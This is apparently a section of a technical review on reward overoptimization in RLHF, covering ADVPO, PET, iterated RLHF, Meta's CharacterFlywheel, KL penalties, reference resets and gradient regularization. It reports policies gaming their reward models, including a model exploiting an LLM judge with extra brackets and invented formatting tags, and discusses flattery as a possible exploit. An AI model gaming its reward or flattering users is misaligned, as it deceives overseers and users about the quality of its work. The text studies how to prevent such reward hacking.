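An ensemble requires developers to run several reward models during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use only one. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding $e(x,y)$, and the last layer multiplies it by a vector of weights $\phi$ to give the reward. They estimate the uncertainty as

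$$U(x,y)=b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)},\qquad M=\kappa I+\sum_{\text{labelled responses}}e\,e^\top$$

where $b$ sets the overall scale and $\kappa$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible. This is closely related to the coverage measure for linear models described earlier. For example, if 100 labelled responses have the embedding $(1,0)$ and four have $(0,1)$, then, ignoring $\kappa$, the uncertainty is $0.1b$ for another response of the first kind and $0.5b$ for one of the second. The calculation is cheap because $M^{-1}$ stays the same throughout policy training. The theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network.

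The simplest use of $U$ is to subtract a multiple of it from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic, because it assumes a different worst case for every response. Their method, ADVPO, instead looks for a single worst set of weights:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi^\top e(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

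Here $\hat\phi$ contains the learned weights and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an acceptable reference response, such as one that a person wrote. If $g$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the worst weights reduce the policy's estimated advantage by $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$. Suppose half of the policy's responses differ from the references in one direction and half differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Penalizing each response separately would lower the reward of both halves, even though any error in the weights that overrates one half underrates the other. ADVPO applies no penalty in this case because the differences cancel in $g$.

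The first experiments used a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters and a proxy with 7 billion, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. PPO led to overoptimization on both datasets, and the estimated uncertainty generally grew with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models gave less reliable uncertainty estimates, which on summaries tended to fall as the error grew.

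ADVPO avoided the decline in gold reward on both tasks. Its policy also stayed much closer to the SFT policy, so the method works at least partly by limiting drift. Still, Zhang and colleagues describe ADVPO as distributionally robust optimization, and they tested it on overoptimization before Ackermann and colleagues wrote that nobody had investigated such methods. The ADVPO work contradicts that claim if distribution-shift adaptation includes robust methods.

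They also trained reward models on human preferences and compared the final policies using GPT-4 together with human judges. The table shows how often ADVPO's response won, tied or lost.

| Opponent | Dialogue: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20% | 75 / 7 / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 36 / 40 / 25% | 55 / 6 / 39% |
| Separate penalty for each response | 36 / 40 / 25% | 67 / 3 / 30% |
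| Ensemble of three 7B models | 29 / 49 / 22% | 60 / 7 / 33% |
| ADVPO without reference responses | 37 / 33 / 31% | 74 / 9 / 17% |

On summaries, much of ADVPO's benefit depended on the reference responses. ADVPO beat PPO by 57 percentage points, and it beat a version of itself without references by the same margin. Its lead over PPO was only 16 points when PPO also had references. On dialogue, where the references varied in quality, giving them to PPO made almost no difference.

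### Training the reward model against best-of-$n$

Another reply to the problem of distant policies is to make the reward model pessimistic about responses that optimization actually produces. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. Starting from an ordinary reward model, it repeats two steps:

1. choose a response to each prompt by best-of-$n$ sampling with the current reward model;
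2. update the reward model to lower the scores of these responses relative to reference responses, while keeping its loss on the human preference pairs low.

Best-of-$n$ sampling makes this practical because the policy doesn't have to be retrained each time the reward model changes. On Reddit summaries, PET raised the win rate of best-of-$n$ against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu, Kang and colleagues then ran PPO on the new reward model without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data, but it generally did as well as or better than policies trained with DPO, RPO and $\chi$PO. This suggests a large KL divergence need not cause overoptimization if the reward model is suitably pessimistic.

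PET uses no human labels for the new responses, so it lowers the scores of good and bad ones alike unless the old preference pairs support them. A real improvement that never appeared in those pairs could lose its reward along with the exploits. The theoretical guarantee applies only to best-of-$n$ sampling, and only to matching best-of-$n$ policies that the dataset covers. PPO without a KL penalty can move much further than best-of-$n$, to responses that PET never sampled and whose scores its training did not directly lower.

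## Avoiding the shift: fresh labels, reference resets and gradient regularization

Developers who use adaptation methods let the policy drift and try to make old preference data useful for its new responses. They can instead pay people to label the new responses, or steer the policy toward responses that the old reward model still scores accurately.

Fresh labels reduce overoptimization but have not eliminated it, and they are expensive. Steering the policy to avoid distribution shift needs no new labels. In 2026, Michael Noukhovitch and the three researchers who developed OCRM reported that this steering can work well without any correction to the reward model, which casts doubt on how much OCRM's reweighting contributed.

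### Labelling the policy's new responses

In iterated RLHF, the current policy generates new pairs of responses after each round of reinforcement learning, people label them, and developers train a new reward model before optimizing the policy again. The next round therefore starts with a reward model trained on responses like the policy's own.

The main drawback is the amount of labelling. In the OCRM experiments, a gold model labelled 278,496 pairs. At one minute per pair, this would take people about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A new round would need new labels.

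Much smaller batches of fresh labels can still help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each with labels on 1,000 prompts. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and mainly 70-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human labelers. The KL penalty was tiny, so the policy could drift a long way. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive at that distance when every round restarted from the SFT policy.

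Training the reward model on pooled data from all rounds worked best. Pooling also quadruples the amount of data, which reduces overoptimization by itself, as Gao and colleagues found. But a reward model trained only on the latest batch, which was no larger than the first, also avoided the collapse, so the labels helped partly because they were fresh.

Restarting from the SFT policy was the safest choice, although it discards the previous round's training. Policies that continued from the previous round retained the effects of overoptimization. After overoptimizing in the second round, they had average gold scores of zero or below in the third and fourth, even with new reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning that the policies' responses had become too uniform for further training to change much.

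Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case, the language model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. In each cycle, it collected conversations with the latest model, had annotators compare responses, and trained new reward models with 70 billion parameters. After the public launch, it also compared each new version with the previous one in a week-long trial on randomly chosen users.

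The team wanted to increase engagement. They measured its breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much people used them when they did). Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from users, the reward model preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the trial, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. A year of fresh labels had not prevented this, because the policy could still move too far within one cycle.

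They now aim for a reward model win rate of about 60%, keep it below 65%, and treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. The next three versions increased engagement again. One failure is weak evidence for a precise threshold, but the rule is a sensible form of early stopping. Engagement is an imperfect measure of what is good for users, so the trials could not detect a model that kept people talking by flattering them.

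### When fresh labels fail to correct an error

New labels correct an error only if the new pairs contain evidence about it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies preference data in which the preferred responses tend to share an unwanted bias. Reinforcement learning amplified the bias until nearly every response had it. The researchers then sampled four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added the results to the old data. Over several rounds, this reduced both the amplification and the improvement in win rate.

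By then, both responses in most new pairs were biased. Such pairs contain no direct evidence about whether the bias is good or bad, but they do train the reward model to rely on other differences between responses, which may be why the bias lost influence. To learn that people dislike the bias, the reward model would need pairs in which only one response has it, and a policy that always shows the bias will not produce any.

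A reward model that is too simple can make the policy swing back and forth, even if every label is correct. The earlier reward model can only fit a straight line to length, although quality peaks at 300 words. Once the policy writes 500 words, a line fitted to new labels slopes down, and training against it makes the answers shorter. If they shrink to 100 words, the next line slopes up again, so the policy may not settle at 300 words. Pooling the old and new labels would dampen the swings.

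Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this feedback between policy and reward model as a game in which the policy moves first. Ordinary training ignores the fact that the policy's responses will shape the next reward model. They derive the missing term and simplify it. For a reward model trained on numerical ratings, the simplified term adds to each response's reward a multiple of

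$$-\big(r_\theta(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

Responses that the reward model overrates therefore lose reward, and those it underrates gain reward. The change is larger when training the reward model on a response would strongly alter that response's score. Since the true reward $r^*$ is unknown, a practical version uses the difference between the two latest reward models' scores. A response whose score has just fallen was probably overrated.

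In small simulations, ordinary iterated training was most likely to fail when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward, the same misspecification that makes covariate shift harmful in theory. Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 iterations. On 817 test questions, the practical version won 242 comparisons with ordinary iterated training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that used the true preference labels to choose among responses won 440 and lost 256, but developers would not have those labels at that stage.

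### What the KL penalty limits

Developers who cannot afford new labels usually rely on the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common implementation. Each token incurs a penalty of $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's log probability and the reference model's, and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response.

The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved. It can be as large for a harmless change in wording as for a change that exploits the reward model, and it also applies to real improvements. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. It keeps the policy close to the training data without steering it toward outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

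The penalty also has other uses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when $\beta$ is zero, nothing in the objective refers to the original model, so the policy may lose abilities it already had. The penalty can also stabilize training. In experiments reported in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it from GRPO made the error rise during training when rewards were sparse. However, that penalty measured the distance from the policy that had just generated the data, not from a fixed reference model.

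Some recent training uses no KL penalty, especially when a fixed rule calculates the reward. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, and this check stays accurate however far the policy drifts. The main reason for the penalty then disappears, but the penalty would still slow learning. According to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while Kimi K2's developers kept it for stability.

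In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) also kept a very small penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). Other researchers had argued that a model learning to reason step by step is bound to diverge from its starting point. Liu, Diao and colleagues reply that this mostly applies to models without supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already reason coherently.

### Moving the reference model

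Even a small penalty can become a problem in long runs, because it grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, until it outweighs the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) puts this point at a few hundred steps in standard training with checkable answers. ProRL, a 2025 method, addresses this with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimizer. The 2025 ablation of OCRM tested nearly the same change, called "PPO + New KL".

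Liu, Diao and colleagues used resets to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight successive runs. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, with the other settings unchanged, scores kept improving. Several later resets coincided with new data, different rewards or longer responses, so their effect is unclear. The rewards came from fixed checks, so these runs do not show whether resets help with an inaccurate reward model. For its chat model, Meta changed the reference model more gradually, using a moving average of earlier checkpoints.

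Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues applied resets to RLHF in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*. They trained one reward model, never updated it, and usually reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives win rates on Reddit summaries, judged by the gold model.

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
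| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for the fourth. They made little difference with DPO. The researchers suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with narrow peaks for the policy to exploit.

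### Why a weaker penalty is not enough

Moving the reference model closer to the policy reduces the penalty, so resets might seem to be a complicated way of choosing a smaller $\beta$. In theory they are. If training reaches the optimum in every round, round $k$ ends at

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{k\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

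which is also the optimum for a single run with penalty $\beta/k$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ should therefore give the same policy as one long run at 0.06.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared these two settings. After 1,200 steps, the learned rewards were roughly equal, as the formula predicts, but the gold score was much higher with resets. No fixed value of $\beta$ matched resets. Lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/k$ in round $k$, while keeping the original reference model, worked better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets.

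The formula describes only the optimum, and training stops before reaching it. Two policies can earn the same learned reward with very different responses, so the route training takes can matter. With resets, each round begins with a strong penalty that holds the new policy near the one the previous round found, which a weaker penalty centred on the SFT policy does not do. The researchers argue that the later part of each round also moves the policy to where small changes have little effect on its reward, and that the reward model tends to be more accurate there.

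### From small gradients to accurate rewards

Ideally, training would maximize the learned reward while keeping the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses low. Calculating that loss requires new preference labels. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues replace it with a quantity that needs none, the squared length (norm) of the policy gradient. Write $\psi$ for the policy's parameters and $J(\psi)$ for its average learned reward. The objective becomes

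$$\max_\psi\; J(\psi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\psi J(\psi)\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the gradient regularization. Pessimistic methods lower the reward of uncertain responses, whereas this method leaves the reward alone and changes which policies training prefers.

Their justification has three steps.

1. **Small gradients favour flat maxima.** The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but real training wanders around the top. On a sharp peak, even a short distance from the top brings a large gradient. Penalizing large gradients therefore favours broad, flat peaks, where changing the parameters slightly barely affects the reward.
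2. **Flat maxima mean few sharp pairs.** Call a pair of responses sharp if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their learned rewards differ by more than $K$. The proof assumes that the policy chooses a point in continuous space by adding normally distributed noise $Z$ to an average response. Shifting the parameters then shifts the average response, so a reward that is stable under the first kind of change is stable under the second. It also assumes that the slope of the learned reward changes gradually, by at most $s$ per unit of distance.
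3. **Sharp pairs mean an inaccurate reward model.** Assume that the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two responses within $\delta$ of each other then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If $K$ is larger than this, the reward model must be wrong about every sharp pair.

For the second step, let $G$ be the proof's upper bound on the slope of the learned reward at the average response. A flatter maximum gives a smaller $G$. The probability that two responses from the policy form a sharp pair is at most

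$$2\,P\big(\lVert Z\rVert > \rho\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{s}\Big(\frac{K}{\delta} - G\Big)$$

because a sharp pair needs at least one response more than $\rho$ from the average. The third step shows that the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's pairs exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair})$$

For example, suppose nearby responses differ in true reward by at most 0.5, so annotators choose the better one at most 62% of the time. The reward model gives some of these pairs scores more than 2 apart, which implies a preference of at least 88%. If 10% of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

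Flatness reduces the number of sharp pairs, which lowers the *minimum* possible error, but the actual error may still be large for other reasons. Flat maxima avoid one kind of mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that their argument does not cover the others.

Applying the proof to language is also difficult. Text is discrete, so the distance between two responses has to come from some measure of meaning. The assumption about the true reward is reasonable for the style of a summary, but less so in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

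### The finite-difference update

Calculating the gradient of a squared gradient norm exactly would be expensive for a large model. The method approximates it by comparing gradients at two nearby points. With $\mathcal{L} = -J$ as the loss and $\eta$ as the learning rate, each update calculates

$$g_1 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi), \qquad g_2 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi + \varepsilon g_1), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\Big[g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)\Big]$$

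The second gradient comes from a point slightly uphill on the loss. The more sharply the loss curves between the two points, the more the gradients differ and the more the extra term changes the ordinary update. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so $g_1$ cancels and the update uses the gradient at the shifted point, apart from clipping of large gradients.

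Both gradients use the same responses, so regularization adds little time. In one setup, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

Strictly, the second gradient needs either responses from the shifted policy or importance weights that correct for the difference between the policies. But this correction doesn't always help, even when the density ratios are mild. The weights ranged from about 0.6 to 1.4, yet in a test with one random seed, ignoring the difference gave the best win rate at three of the four regularization strengths. At $\gamma = 0.001$, the win rate was 58.4% with no correction, 49.4% with weights and 49.3% with new responses.

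### Is the reward model more accurate there?

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this directly by sampling pairs from the policy during training, labelling them with the gold model, and calculating the reward model's loss on those pairs. In a run with resets, the gradient norm jumped at the start of each round and fell after the learned reward had levelled off. The reward model's loss and a separate measure of sharpness, based on 32 random changes to the parameters, fell with it.

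These quantities could fall together for some other reason, so a second experiment, which varied the regularization itself, is more convincing. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, stronger regularization led to a lower loss, and the strongest settings brought it below its value on the initial policy's responses. This did not happen with a KL penalty or with resets. Part of the drop might come from the policy writing pairs that are easier to judge, since the loss depends on the pairs' difficulty as well as the reward model's mistakes.

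### Results on chat and mathematics

The main RLHF test used AlpacaFarm, and GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preference pairs and judged the final responses. The table shows win rates against the dataset's reference responses.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
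| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every model size, but the gain was large only for the 3B model. That result comes from one run, and the researchers tried just two KL penalty strengths at that size, versus five for the smaller models. When they repeated the whole process three times with the 1.5B model, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model and worst in the other two. The researchers stopped all of these runs early, based on the win rate during training, so the results compare each run's best point and do not show how badly each method would eventually decline.

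The evidence on summaries also has a gap, because the comparison of resets with GRPO did not include gradient regularization. In the test of reused responses, which also used Pythia 1B and the gold model, gradient regularization had a best win rate of 58.4%, lower than the 62.2% for GRPO with a tuned KL penalty and far below the 78.1% for resets. The runs in that test may have been shorter, but gradient regularization has not been shown to beat resets on this task.

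The clearest case of exploitation came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule-based check of the answer or from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which judged each answer and could see the correct one. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
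| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the 1.5B model ended with almost no correct answers. The 0.5B model learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage, but training with the judge still produced a less accurate model than training with the rule. The 0.5B results are averages of three runs, while the 1.5B results have no measure of variation. The researchers did not tune either kind of regularization for these problems, so a different KL penalty might have done better.

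The results with rule-based rewards support dropping the KL penalty, which lowered the smaller model's performance by eight points and did not help the larger one. They also show that a rule can score responses accurately and still give too much weight to the wrong thing. A response could earn up to 3 points for its format but only 2 for a correct answer, and the unregularized policy concentrated on format.

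On MATH, a harder set of problems, Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without. On the hardest fifth of the problems, unregularized accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularization, it reached 16.2%.

### Flat maxima can be wrong

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that a reward model may have maxima that are flat but incorrect. Gradient regularization could then lead the policy to exploit the reward model, and a falling gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no reward with this property.

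Some familiar biases could plausibly produce a broad, flat maximum in the reward. If a reward model gave the same high score to any answer that flatters the user, however the flattery is worded, small changes to such an answer would leave its reward unchanged. Gradient regularization might even steer training toward this maximum over a narrower one with better answers. Brackets that confuse a judge probably depend on exact formatting, which makes them a favourable test for the method.

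### What this implies for reweighting

The 2026 results suggest that moving the KL reference can help even if the reward model stays the same. Pythia 1B did better with resets alone than with OCRM, although the training algorithms differed and the scores are not directly comparable. Reweighting is not necessary for a gain of this size.

The newer work also suggests that OCRM may have done better when it retrained the reward model less often because long rounds give the policy time to settle in a flatter region, where the old reward model is more accurate. PPO's value function was the earlier suspected cause, but GRPO has no value function and also generally did better with longer intervals between resets.

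The weights may still be useful. Resets did not improve Qwen 2.5 1.5B on summaries, whereas OCRM had. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues did not compare against OCRM or combine resets with a reweighted reward model. Comparing GRPO with resets under the original reward model and under a reweighted one would show whether correcting for the shift helps when the policy already avoids the worst of it.
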